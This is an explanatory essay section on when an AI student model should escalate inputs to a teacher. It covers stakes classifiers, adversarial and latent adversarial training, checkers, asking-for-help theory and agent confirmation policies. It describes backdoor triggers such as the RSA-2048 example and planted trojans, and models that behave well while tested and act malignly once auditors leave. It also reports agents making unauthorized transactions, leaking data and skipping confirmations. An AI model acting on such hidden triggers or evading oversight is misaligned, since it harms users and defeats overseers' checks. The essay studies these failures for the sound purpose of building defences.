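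Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, measured this in web security, where a fast model screens every request to a website and passes suspicious ones to a slower examiner. They trained detectors on all but one kind of attack and tested them on the missing kind. One held-out kind was path traversal, which tricks a server into revealing files outside the permitted folder. Across ten training runs, the ModernBERT detector assigned 37% to 60% of these requests a probability below 5% of being an attack. When its threshold was set to escalate 5% of harmless requests, it caught 50% to 81% of the path traversal attacks. It caught nearly all of the same attacks when its training had included path traversal.

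A lower threshold helps with inputs a classifier is unsure about, but does little for those it scores near the minimum. Similarly, in medical triage, *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) found that most models were at least as confident when they badly underestimated a patient's urgency as when they were right, although GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were exceptions.

Defenders of the second view can reply that the classifier faces an easier version of the problem. The student has to find the right answer among many, while the classifier only has to give a coarse yes or no, and one of its two kinds of error does little harm. The web security study also has evidence for this. JEV, the small model from the grading study, and another general model called Clef each caught at least 97.6% of every kind of attack at the same 5% false-alarm rate, although the team had not trained them on any attacks.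 Their undisclosed training data may have included these public attacks, but JEV also flagged all nine attacks in the test that became public after its release.

JEV was far less precise on another test. Kisielewicz and colleagues took real attacks and replaced the harmful part with legitimate values, and JEV still escalated 37% of the resulting harmless requests. It seems to react to a request's overall appearance. These false alarms would be a serious fault in a system that blocked users, but they are tolerable in one that only sends requests for closer review.

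The reply is convincing when dangerous inputs broadly resemble one another. It is weaker for blind spots like ModernBERT's, because a developer has to discover them before fixing them through, for example, adversarial training.

### How good a stakes classifier must be

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 inputs are high-stakes. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the same share of ChatGPT messages, one in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose also that the classifier has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a *detection rate* of 43%, meaning that it flags 43% of high-stakes inputs, for a miss rate of 57%. These are the figures for the best activation probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025). An activation probe is a tiny classifier that reads a running model's internal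 activations.

The system needlessly escalates 1% of the 999,900 harmless inputs, or about 10,000. It catches 43 high-stakes inputs and leaves 57 with the student. Only about one flagged input in 230 is high-stakes, but the teacher still sees only 1% of the traffic, so the needless escalations matter less than the 57 misses.

To find the detection rate a developer needs, let H be the number of high-stakes inputs, M the number of misses the developer can accept, and d the detection rate. The classifier misses H(1 − d) inputs, and this must be no more than M. Therefore

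d ≥ 1 − M/H.

| Acceptable misses per million inputs | Required detection rate |
|---|---|
| 57 | 43% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 1 | 99% |
| 0.01 (one in 100 million inputs) | 99.99% |

The required detection rate rises as a service grows. With a billion inputs a day and the same share of high-stakes ones, missing at most one high-stakes input a day requires detecting 99.999% of them.

A miss does harm only if the student then makes a serious error. If that happens on a share e of the missed inputs, the expected number of catastrophic errors is H(1 − d)e. Keeping it at or below C requires

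d ≥ 1 − C/(He).

Suppose the developer can accept one catastrophic error in ten million inputs, so C is 0.1 per million. If the student errs on 1% of the high-stakes inputs the classifier misses, a detection rate of 90% is enough. But the classifier and the student may fail on the same inputs. If the student errs on half of the missed inputs, the required detection rate is 99.8%. A classifier with a fairly high miss rate can therefore be more useful than one that misses fewer inputs but tends to miss the ones the student gets wrong.

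Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate but produces more false alarms. Anthropic handles this trade-off with two stages. The first is fast and errs toward blocking. It flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones in a set of 52 real cases. The second stage rechecks only the flagged actions, so it can remove correct flags but can't catch what the first stage missed. Adding it cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. At these rates, the million inputs would produce about 85,000 false alarms and 7 misses with the first stage alone, and 4,000 false alarms and 17 misses with both.

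If the teacher is a larger model and the budget allows, using the first stage alone is safer. If the teacher is a person, reviewing 85,000 false alarms at five minutes each would take about 7,000 hours, and people stop paying attention. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers approve or reject an agent's commands and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each session. The testers caught about 17% of these early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. With a human teacher, it may be worth accepting ten extra misses to avoid 81,000 false alarms.

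## Third view: train a catastrophe detector against an adversary

The third view is that developers should look for a detector's misses before the system goes into use, rather than learn about them from real losses. In *adversarial training*, an adversary, which may be a person or another model, tries to find inputs on which the system would do something catastrophic. The developer trains the system on whatever the adversary finds, and repeats this until the adversary finds nothing more. In 2016, Christiano argued for using this method to prevent catastrophes, and Redwood Research later tried it on a classifier that detects injuries in short stories.

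In *Why I'm excited about Redwood Research's current project*, Christiano presents adversarial training as a way to deal with systems that behave well in training, while people are in control, but badly afterwards. Neither better oversight nor a high average score rules out bad behavior that occurs only on inputs that training never included. Christiano disclosed that he had proposed the project and was on Redwood's board, so he was not a neutral judge of its value.

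### An oracle that marks catastrophes

In Christiano's 2016 model of learning with catastrophes, an agent acts over a series of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a *transcript* of everything the agent observed and did. For an assistant that pays bills, an episode might be a single invoice. The transcript would contain the emails the assistant read, any phone calls it asked for, and the payment it made.

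During training, the developer can show any transcript to an *oracle*, which decides whether it is catastrophic. Because the oracle can judge invented transcripts as well as real ones, training can start before the agent has acted in the world. The oracle should label a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that a developer could reasonably expect the agent to handle them.

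The requirement of a bad decision excludes bad luck. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of notes on Christiano's work, gives the example of an alien invasion, where the agent is at fault if it invited the aliens but not if they simply arrived. Without this requirement, the problem would have no solution, because an oracle that used only outcomes would flag every agent: some environment produces the bad outcome whatever the agent does. The requirement of plausible observations excludes unfair tests, such as an invoice for which the seller, the bank and the phone company all confirm the same false account number.

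Once the agent is deployed, a single catastrophic transcript counts as total failure. The agent also cannot consult the oracle, because nobody has time to review each action beforehand. The quality of a learning algorithm therefore depends on the probability of a catastrophe during deployment and the reward the agent earns if there is none. The goal is to earn about as much reward as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision, assuming such a policy exists.

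### Replacing an impossible search with a game

If the developer could consult the oracle without limit, the problem would be easy. Before each episode, the developer would harden the agent as follows:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and show each transcript to the oracle.
2. If a transcript is catastrophic, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and return to step 1.

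The real episode begins only when step 1 finds no catastrophe. This procedure always ends if the agent is a competent learner, because each pass through step 2 gives it another example, and it needs only a limited number of examples to learn the best catastrophe-free policy.

Step 1 is infeasible because the number of environments grows exponentially with the amount the agent can read. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 possible emails of 100 words. Most are gibberish, but the developer cannot tell in advance which of the others are dangerous.

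Christiano therefore replaces the search with a game. An adversary B plays the part of the environment, and the agent A plays itself. Before each real episode, the developer runs these steps:

1. Set a counter to zero.
2. Let A and B take turns until they have produced a transcript.
3. If the oracle marks it as catastrophic, add it to A's training data with a reward of −1 and to B's with a reward of +1, then return to step 1.
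4. Otherwise, add it to B's training data with a reward of −1 and add one to the counter. Return to step 2 unless the counter has reached N.

The agent is deployed only after N games in a row without a catastrophe. Suppose N is 1,000 and B would still win one game in a hundred. The chance that B loses all 1,000 is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. A long clean run is good evidence that B can no longer find catastrophes. It is evidence about real use only if B's games are at least as likely to cause a catastrophe as real situations are.

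*low vs high stakes alignment* warns that training two opponents together can stall when one always wins, because neither then gets useful feedback. Christiano considers slow or failed convergence an important research problem, but less likely to be fatal than failures the adversary never finds.

### What changes when the student can escalate

The agent in Christiano's model has to act alone, but a student can hand flagged inputs over to its teacher. The developer can therefore apply the same adversarial training to a catastrophe detector. The adversary proposes an input and an output, and it wins if the oracle judges the pair catastrophic but the detector doesn't flag it. The teacher can serve as the oracle during training.

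As with a stakes classifier, flagging is easier than acting well, and each false alarm does little harm. If the teacher is reliable, a detector that flags everything would prevent every catastrophe. It is harder to keep misses extremely rare while cutting false alarms to a number the teacher can handle.

Christiano likewise accepts a fairly high false-alarm rate in Redwood's project. But he wants misses to be so rare that the model probably never fails catastrophically, even if it handles many times more inputs than it did in training and the input distribution shifts in an unlucky way.

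Redwood's system drew new story continuations from a text generator until the classifier accepted one, as Ziegler explained on AXRP, rather than escalating. This takes little compute, but each new draw is another chance for a bad continuation to get past the classifier. Suppose that on some input a student proposes a catastrophic output 99% of the time, and the detector misses 1% of those and raises no false alarms. If the first flag sends the input to the teacher, a catastrophe gets through 0.99% of the time. If the system instead keeps drawing new outputs, the accepted output is catastrophic about half the time, because a safe output is about as rare as a miss. Resampling therefore works badly on inputs where the student is reliably wrong, though it works well where the student is usually safe.

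### Verification and transparency

In 2018, Christiano listed adversarial training as one of three kinds of technique for improving worst-case performance. He illustrated its main weakness by supposing that the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. A year is about 2^25 seconds, so the adversary would find about 24 failures in a year and only ten more in a thousand years. The real world is far more varied than any test, so users would keep encountering failures that the adversary had missed.

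*Verification* is the search for a mathematical certificate that no input makes the system behave badly. The adversary searches for an input that would rule out such a certificate. The simplest certificate would list every input and show that the system handles each one well, which is as impractical as the hardening procedure. A cleverer proof covers many inputs at once.

Verification is difficult for large networks, and it also requires a precise definition of "badly". Christiano suggested using a slow model of the overseer as the specification. The deployed system wouldn't need to run this model, so verification could produce a system that is reliable like the slow model but faster.

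Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that most verification methods assume unlimited fast access to the specification, whereas consulting an overseer takes a lot of resources. He expected a worst-case guarantee to need orders of magnitude more queries than training does. Christiano replied that this might not hold if the property is easy to satisfy and the main task is hard, and Shah agreed that it was not a clear obstacle in every case. As an extreme example, anyone can certify that the always-flagging detector has no misses, but it is much harder to certify a detector with a tolerable false-alarm rate.

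*Transparency* means understanding a model's internals well enough to predict when it will fail. The adversary could then search where failures are likely, and the developer could create suitable training examples. But repeatedly training against the failures people can see may leave hidden ones in place. Christiano therefore advised treating a potential catastrophe found this way as a near miss that calls for seriously reworking the project, unless the developer has great confidence in the method. *low vs high stakes alignment* adds that developers who are racing each other may not stop to do this.

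### Malign and benign failures

Christiano's hopes for these techniques rest on a distinction between two kinds of failure. In a *benign* failure, a system encounters something new, doesn't know how to handle it, and performs poorly. In a *malign* failure, it continues to act competently but toward a goal that nobody intended. For example, a payments assistant fails benignly if it overlooks an altered account number, and malignly if it waits until the auditors have left and then moves the money to its own account.

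Malign failures may be easier to find by looking inside a model, because they require skill, and a model trained by gradient descent acquires skill only in the parts that training exercises. The parts that produce a malign failure should therefore also be active on ordinary training inputs, where a developer can study them. If the model would behave differently under some condition, it must in some sense be testing for that condition during training. *low vs high stakes alignment* questions whether this claim is true, and Christiano himself called the whole discussion extremely subtle.

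The argument is much less useful for confident mistakes. A wrong account number and a tenfold overdose are benign failures, however much harm they do, and Christiano thought that eliminating such failures in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible. He acknowledged that they can be disastrous in high-stakes situations, just as human incompetence can. Escalating these cases is reasonable because the system can be safe even if the student never learns the right dose.

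Redwood's classifier also makes errors that are unintentional, while a malign model might wait for an opportunity to cause harm. Christiano estimated that this and other limits of the analogy reduced the project's usefulness by a factor closer to two than to a hundred.

### Why the teacher must be stronger than the student

Every version of the game depends on an oracle that can recognize a catastrophe. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* describes ten smart people who check an unaligned system's proposals for hidden traps, and concludes that the system would probably find something harmful they would miss. Christiano suspected that researchers were pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined a model much smarter than its overseer. He hoped that amplification would keep the overseer smarter than the model.

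This part of the plan is more realistic for escalation because a student is normally weaker than its teacher. But an oracle's mistakes leave gaps in the training data and also steer the adversary's search away from the inputs the oracle misjudges. Suppose the adversary finds the fraudulent invoice and the oracle wrongly approves the payment. The adversary then gets a reward of −1, which trains it to stop producing such invoices.

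The adversary also needs an advantage over the detector, which could come from tools, more time, or people. Redwood decided against training a model to write attacks because an adversary built from the same base model would have roughly the same knowledge as the classifier.

### Describing inputs that nobody can produce

Some dangerous inputs are impossible to construct during training, however capable the adversary is. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public challenge to find its two prime factors. Nobody had published the factors when he was writing. A model could behave well until it reads the correct factors, then behave badly. It can check them with one multiplication, but finding them is extremely hard, so even an adversary that understood the model perfectly could be unable to trigger the bad behavior in training. If someone later publishes the factors,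 the model will fail when it reads them in use.

In *relaxed adversarial training*, the adversary can win by describing a class of inputs instead of producing one. Christiano calls such a description a *pseudo-input*, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". He requires that a model can feasibly behave acceptably on every allowed pseudo-input, and that the adversary can easily find one on which the model fails, if any exists. The first requirement rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", which no model could pass.

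Evan Hubinger develops this proposal in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. He lets the adversary use much more general descriptions and weights each one by how likely it is to matter. If α is a description, the estimated risk is

max over α of P(α) × P(unacceptable behavior | α),

where P(α) is the probability that an input fitting α arrives in use. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone publishes the factors and the model reads them, and that it would then certainly misbehave. The risk is 1%. If a message from aliens would also set it off but has a one-in-a-billion chance of arriving, that description has almost no influence on training. The formula is exact only if a single description fits all the bad inputs and no others.

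This shifts the difficulty from the adversary to whoever estimates these probabilities. The estimator has to predict a model's behavior on inputs that nobody can produce, so Hubinger concludes that the approach's success depends mostly on transparency. The overseer should be uncertain by default and approve a model only when it can tell that it would have seen any unacceptable behavior. The hardest requirement to meet is that some competitive model can pass this inspection.

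Escalation helps here if someone can check the description with little compute. Once the adversary has described the RSA trigger, the detector can multiply any large numbers in an incoming message and escalate if the product is RSA-2048. This doesn't require factoring the number or repairing the student. It fails if the model's trigger is hidden in an obfuscated calculation, because working out what such a calculation responds to can take a lot of compute.

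### Attacking a model's internal activations

Letting the adversary change a model's internal activations directly is a practical form of relaxation. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network into an early part f and a later part g. Ordinary adversarial training adds a small disturbance δ to the input x. Their method adds it to the activations f(x) instead, and trains the network to minimize

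the sum over examples of max over δ of Loss(g(f(x) + δ), y),

where y is the correct output and the size of δ cannot exceed a limit ε. The hope is that an internal disturbance can produce a failure even when nobody knows an input that would.

To test this, the team planted *trojans*, hidden triggers that cause a wrong answer, and then trained the networks on clean data without the triggers. They measured how well each method combined ordinary accuracy with robustness. In image classification, internal disturbances improved this measure 68% more than input disturbances did, both for trojans triggered by a patch and for 18 kinds of attack not used in training. For trojans triggered by natural features of an image, the improvement was only 1.5% greater. On Redwood's injury data, it was 1.1% greater for attacks written by people and 1.0% greater for trojans.

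In some configurations, both methods of robustness training made a language model more susceptible to its trojan. A developer who tests only against known attacks could therefore see an improvement while an unknown failure becomes more likely.

A newer paper, *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026), attributes a weakness of existing methods of this kind to the narrow range of bad behavior their disturbances produce. Its method learns several disturbances that push the model in different directions. This improved resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) while keeping needless refusals low. The result suggests that making the adversary stronger is of limited use if it keeps finding the same failure.

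### Could anyone know that the search was complete?

Shah's main doubt about adversarial training was that the developer has to find every way a model could fail, because a single missed failure could be enough for a catastrophe. He thought it plausible that a well-informed adversary could find them all, but very hard to *know* that it had. He still supported the research because it would remove some failures even without a guarantee. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gives a reason to share his doubt. Many safety researchers had assumed that systems would become robust as they became more capable, but superhuman game-playing systems turned out to be highly vulnerable to attack.

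A clean test record offers some reassurance if failures are random. Hubinger considers a model that has behaved acceptably in n independent trials and will face m more in use, all drawn from the same distribution. If every possible rate of acceptable behavior was equally likely beforehand, the probability of at least one failure in use is

m/(n + m + 1).

After a million clean trials, the estimated chance of at least one failure is about 0.1% over the next thousand uses and 50% over the next million. The assumption about prior rates is deliberately pessimistic, but a heavily used student could still pass a million uses within days.

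The formula is not reassuring if a model looks for signs that it is being tested, such as the date, and behaves badly only when it finds none. Such a model could pass all n trials even if it were certain to fail in use. Christiano proposed combining the three techniques to address doubts like Shah's, since transparency might reveal that a model looks for such signs. He offered this as a research direction, without proof that it would work.

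### Can a checker that is good on average certify the worst case?

In Christiano's plan, developers repeatedly ask an amplified model to find an input on which the current student would behave malignly. This checker is also a product of ordinary training, so at best it performs well on average. In an online exchange, a commenter objected that a checker could do well on every student in its training distribution except the one that developers deploy.

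Christiano replied that about half of the checker's training tasks would be attempts to verify the current student, so a checker that failed at this would not be performing well on average. If the checker fails on 10% of its attempts, that does not mean the student behaves catastrophically on 10% of inputs. Repeating the test should make it unlikely that a flaw escapes every time.

The commenter also pointed out that even if "most" checks are right, a training run of more than 100 steps could still produce a few malign students. Christiano proposed freezing a student that seems safe and testing it for much longer.

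This works very well if each test has an independent 10% chance of missing any given flaw. Six tests then miss it with a probability of 0.1^6, or one in a million. But tests by the same checker may fail together, because what makes a flaw hard to find the first time often makes it hard the sixth time. The table compares three cases in which a single test misses 10% of flaws on average:

| How hard the flaws are to find | Missed by 1 test | Missed by 6 tests | Missed by 1,000 tests |
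|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 10% | 0.0001% | Practically none |
| 1% are invisible to the checker, the rest equally hard | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Difficulty varies smoothly, from obvious to nearly invisible | 10% | 2.1% | 0.02% |

For the bottom row, the chance that a test misses a flaw follows a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 0.9. Reducing the chance that every test misses the flaw to one in a million would then take about 380,000 tests instead of six.

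*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) observed the same pattern when language models made repeated attempts at a set of problems. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average success rate over many problems often improved much more slowly, following a power law, because a few problems had extremely low success rates. One model whose results lacked these very hard problems did not follow the power law. So the value of repeated checks depends mostly on the flaws that are hardest to find, and developers have the least data about those.

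Christiano also gave an argument that does not require independent tests. It relies on the same kind of bound as his low-stakes guarantee, which limits how much more total loss a learner can have than the best model in some class, on *any* sequence of tasks. If a model in that class can find the flaw, the checker cannot keep missing it forever. The commenter answered that if the checker's losses so far are 1,000 below the bound, it could fail the next 1,000 checks without exceeding the bound. Christiano agreed and said developers would have to run 1,001 checks, which would probably still be a tiny fraction of all training.

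Correlated misses don't defeat this argument, but it has other weak points. Developers need the bound to know when to stop, and Christiano acknowledged that they don't know its exact value. The guarantee also depends on what the class of models can do. If no model that training can produce can find a flaw, a checker that always misses it does as well as the best of them, so the bound holds while the flaw remains. Christiano accepted that his approach fails if there is no way to train a model that can certify another as safe.

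Repeating a check therefore works well against carelessness but poorly against shared blind spots, which are better addressed by using a different checker. Hubinger makes a similar point about ensembles, in which several models must agree before the system acts. An ensemble adds safety only if each model's chance of being good is fairly independent of the others'. Ten detectors trained on the same transcripts, with labels from the same oracle, may all miss the same fraudulent invoice.

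## Fourth view: ask about the unfamiliar and keep decisions reversible

The first three views rely on a model's judgment of harm, which can share the student's mistakes. On the fourth view, the student should instead ask the teacher about any input unlike those the teacher has already handled. Developers should also set up the student's environment so that few individual decisions can do lasting damage.

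### Surviving every round

The theory behind the first proposal comes from *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024). A student receives T inputs, one per round. For each input, it either acts or escalates to a teacher ("mentor" in the paper), who shows the action they would take. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds.

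The product of a student's chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round is a much stricter measure than their average. If the chance is 99.99% in every round, the average is also 99.99%, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of 100,000 rounds is 0.9999^100,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

The *regret* is the teacher's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the student's. As T grows, the regret should approach zero, and so should the share of inputs the student escalates. This is stricter than the goal in Christiano's low-stakes setting, where the total loss may keep growing as long as the average loss shrinks.

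Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any algorithm's worst-case regret goes to 1 if the share of inputs it escalates goes to zero. In that worst case, the student is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the teacher is perfectly safe.

The proof uses inputs that are numbers between 0 and 1, with two possible actions. It splits this range into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss decides which action is right in each one. The right action is always safe, while the wrong one carries a risk that rises from zero at the edges of a section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. Asking the teacher about one section reveals nothing about the others.

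Suppose the student faces a million inputs and asks 100 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,900 sections and is wrong in about half of them. The average risk per round is about 1 in 80,000, but the chance of getting through all million rounds is about 1 in 240,000.

The student fails because the right actions follow no pattern. It can do much better if the teacher's behavior is learnable, which roughly means the teacher's policy belongs to a known class that is not flexible enough to fit every pattern. The usual measure of this flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy matching every possible way of assigning one of two actions to each input. If the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are not too concentrated in one place, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and share of escalations both go to zero. If an adversary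 can choose each input exactly, the theorem requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is a stricter condition.

### What triggers an escalation

The algorithm keeps a list of candidate policies and gives each a weight. For every new input, it takes these steps:

1. Pick a candidate at random, favoring those with more weight, and note the action it proposes.
2. Among earlier escalated inputs on which the teacher took that same action, find the one most similar to the new input.
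3. If even that one is farther away than a set distance r, escalate and do what the teacher does. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

It also escalates a small random share of inputs and lowers the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the teacher on them.

The model therefore escalates when its input is too far from any known case in which the teacher took the proposed action. Suppose a payments assistant has seen thousands of invoices that list a new account number, and the teacher phoned the seller each time. If the assistant now proposes to pay such an invoice, it has no precedent for paying and must escalate, however confident it is.

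Stakes do not enter the calculation either. The student never observes its payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, and not how likely it was. The guarantee covers every possible pattern of danger that satisfies one assumption, *local generalization*, which carries knowledge from one input to similar ones. If x is the new input and x′ an earlier one, then using the teacher's action for x′ on x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

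L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant that the student does not need to know.

The weights limit how often the student's action differs from the teacher's, and the distance check limits the added risk from each mistake to L × r. If L is 1, r is 0.0001 and the student makes 50 mistakes, its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by at most half a percentage point. The algorithm uses a smaller r for longer runs, so the total risk can shrink even though the student has more rounds to make mistakes in.

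### When an action changes everything that follows

The 2024 result covers only safety and compares the student with the teacher on the same inputs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to students that should also do useful work and whose actions determine which situations they face later.

In one illustration, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. Once a student takes the second action, nothing it does matters, so it can act perfectly from then on. Comparing the student with the teacher on the same inputs would therefore show no fault in its later actions. The 2025 paper instead compares the student's total reward with what the teacher would have earned from the same starting point, which counts the whole loss.

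The same kind of algorithm works here. If each round is worth at most 1, an irreversible mistake loses at most about T in total. Plaut and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall in reward is at most T + 1 times the bound on regret in the safety problem, where regret is summed over rounds. As that bound goes to zero, the average shortfall per round does too. The student needs no resets, and the number of possible situations can be infinite. Earlier guarantees for students with a teacher required a finite number, so that the student could eventually ask about every one.

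### Unfamiliar and dangerous are different things

The algorithm would escalate a request for a limerick about an accountant on a submarine because the request is unfamiliar, even though it is harmless. This wastes a little of the teacher's time. The algorithm might let the student answer a nurse's question about a dose, because that question may be the hundredth of its kind that day. This is safe if the teacher has already answered nearly the same question and that answer also applies to the nurse's.

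Inputs are difficult when they look alike but need different actions. In the 2025 paper's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a distance based on size would be misleading, and a better one would place the two spots far apart. Plaut and colleagues note that the student needs only the distance to the nearest relevant precedent and does not have to construct such an encoding of its inputs.

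But the algorithm can ignore stakes only because a suitable distance between inputs already reflects them. Suppose that using one input's right action on another would turn certain safety into certain catastrophe. The payoff changes by 1, so local generalization requires the two inputs to be at least 1/L apart. A request for a cheese board from someone who takes phenelzine must therefore be far from the same request from someone who takes no medication.

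The approach still differs from a stakes classifier. Few requests mention both phenelzine and cheese, so a detector of unusual inputs might escalate this one without any knowledge of the interaction, which is an advantage when nobody has foreseen the danger. However, the theorems assume that the student measures distances perfectly, and Plaut and colleagues call reliable detection of unfamiliar inputs a major open problem.

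### How long inputs stay unfamiliar

The share of escalations goes to zero, but it can do so extremely slowly. Let n be how many numbers it takes to describe an input. Ignoring constants, the 2025 paper's limit on the share of escalated inputs is

T^(−1/(2n + 2)).

| Numbers per input (n) | Share escalated in a run of a billion inputs | Length of run needed for a share of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 10^8 |
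| 2 | 3% | 10^12 |
| 10 | 39% | 10^44 |
| 100 | 90% | 10^404 |

Each additional number multiplies how many regions the student has to ask about. Language models represent a piece of text with hundreds or thousands of numbers, so under this guarantee a student could escalate almost everything for as long as it was in use.

These are worst-case upper limits, and real inputs tend to cluster. The student in the theorems also starts with no knowledge and learns only by asking. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of examples could greatly improve the limits, and distillation already provides one, since the student trains on a large collection of the teacher's answers. That collection contains few of the rare, high-stakes inputs, so the student learns them poorly, but they are also more likely to look unfamiliar. The theorems do not show whether starting from this collection would reduce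 escalations to a manageable number, so that would have to be tested experimentally.

### Changing what an action can do

In the second proposal, developers can lower ρ, Christiano's bound on the lasting harm from a single output, by changing what happens after the output. This doesn't require a measure of similarity.

Suppose the bank holds every transfer of a house deposit for a day, and someone notices 90% of wrong transfers in that time. The expected loss from a wrong transfer falls from $50,000 to $5,000. Being able to undo an action can reduce the loss further. If deleted files stay in a recovery folder for 30 days, the loss falls from the value of the files to the trouble of restoring them, as long as someone notices they are gone within that time. A spending limit also works, but it should apply to the day's total, because an agent limited to $500 per payment could still spend the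 whole deposit by making 100 payments before anyone looks.

These measures help even when nobody can predict which actions will be harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which agents must finish a task without overwriting a user's changes. The largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.83 out of 1 for avoiding overwrites, slightly below its predecessor's 0.88. Saving a copy before every edit would make most overwritten changes recoverable, whether or not the model detected the conflict.

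Some actions cannot be undone, such as publishing a customer's medical records. Developers can withhold permission for these by type of action. Lin and colleagues contrast this with judging each proposed action separately, and argue that a coarse but reliable set of risk levels may limit the worst harm when fine-grained confidence estimates are wrong. They also point out that help is most useful before an irreversible step, because the teacher may be able to do little afterwards.

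Anthropic isolates an agent's tools in a *sandbox*, an environment where they cannot reach anything outside. This is safe but takes a lot of maintenance because someone has to configure every new capability.

### Confirmation rules in OpenAI's agents

A less restrictive rule allows the action once a person has confirmed it. The *Operator System Card* lists confirmation prompts before critical actions among the safeguards for Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used a computer through its screen and keyboard. OpenAI's later models receive a written *confirmation policy* with their instructions. OpenAI writes the part that covers high-risk actions, and developers who build on the model can adjust another part. Because the policy is text, OpenAI can change it quickly when it finds a problem.

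In tests of these confirmations, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for a general category. If each score is the share of required confirmations that the model requested, it skipped one in 50 for financial transactions and about one in 14 in the general category. The general score has hardly changed across models; GPT-5.2 scored 0.94.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows what the policy adds. OpenAI gave its models office tasks with ambiguous instructions, complicated permissions and at least one safe solution, and counted how often the models did something harmful that the user had not intended.

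| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

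The policy cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by four fifths. Payments are easy to recognize, so a rule based on the type of action should help most with them. Astra was already much more careful and improved little overall, and its rate of data leaks did not fall. The tests were deliberately difficult, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

Astra's remaining 4.3% also shows that a written policy is weaker than a restriction enforced by software. The student model has to notice that the rule applies and then follow it, so the system still depends partly on the model's judgment. Payment software that refuses any transfer without a code from the user's phone would not have this weakness.

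### Harm without a listed action

A list of dangerous actions covers only what its writers thought to include. OpenAI tested this kind of gap with *dots*, always-on agents that run on Astra and have their own confirmation policy. Each dot did a series of related tasks in which its permissions often changed without the user saying so. OpenAI found no severe violations, but moderate ones, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks or editing a shared document, rose from 8.6% of runs with five intermediate tasks to 19.7% with ten. Editing a document is too common to require confirmation every time.

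The gap is much larger for a system that only gives advice, because suggesting a word for a birthday card and telling a nurse the wrong dose are both just sending a reply. Even the content of one message may not be enough to show the stakes. OpenAI also tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the danger, but the whole conversation can.

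One remedy is to check advice just before someone acts on it. A hospital, for example, can require a second signature for any unusually large dose, whether it came from a nurse, a textbook or a chatbot. But this doesn't protect someone at home who reads the wrong dose and takes it, so a general assistant would still need some way to recognize dangerous subjects.

### Teachers who approve everything

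Confirmation works only if the person reads the request. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked by default before running commands or changing files. Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove that users were careless. But in Anthropic's experiment, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the planted commands overall, while the classifier behind auto mode blocked 89%. The classifier stopped 800 that a person had approved, and people stopped six that the classifier had allowed.

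The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have looked more closely. But among real users, about a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts off, and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some commands automatically.

Anthropic responded by making the classifier the default for many users, which moves away from the fourth view and back to relying on a model's judgment. But it kept some fixed rules. The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request, so it no longer has to judge what the user authorized for these actions. That judgment was wrong in most of its earlier misses. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

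Asking less often may make people more attentive. When Claude presented whole plans for approval, users rejected 39% of them, compared with 3% of individual requests. People reject plans for many reasons besides danger, so this is only weak evidence that they would catch a catastrophe. But it does suggest that they read the plans, which supports requiring confirmation for only a short list of actions.

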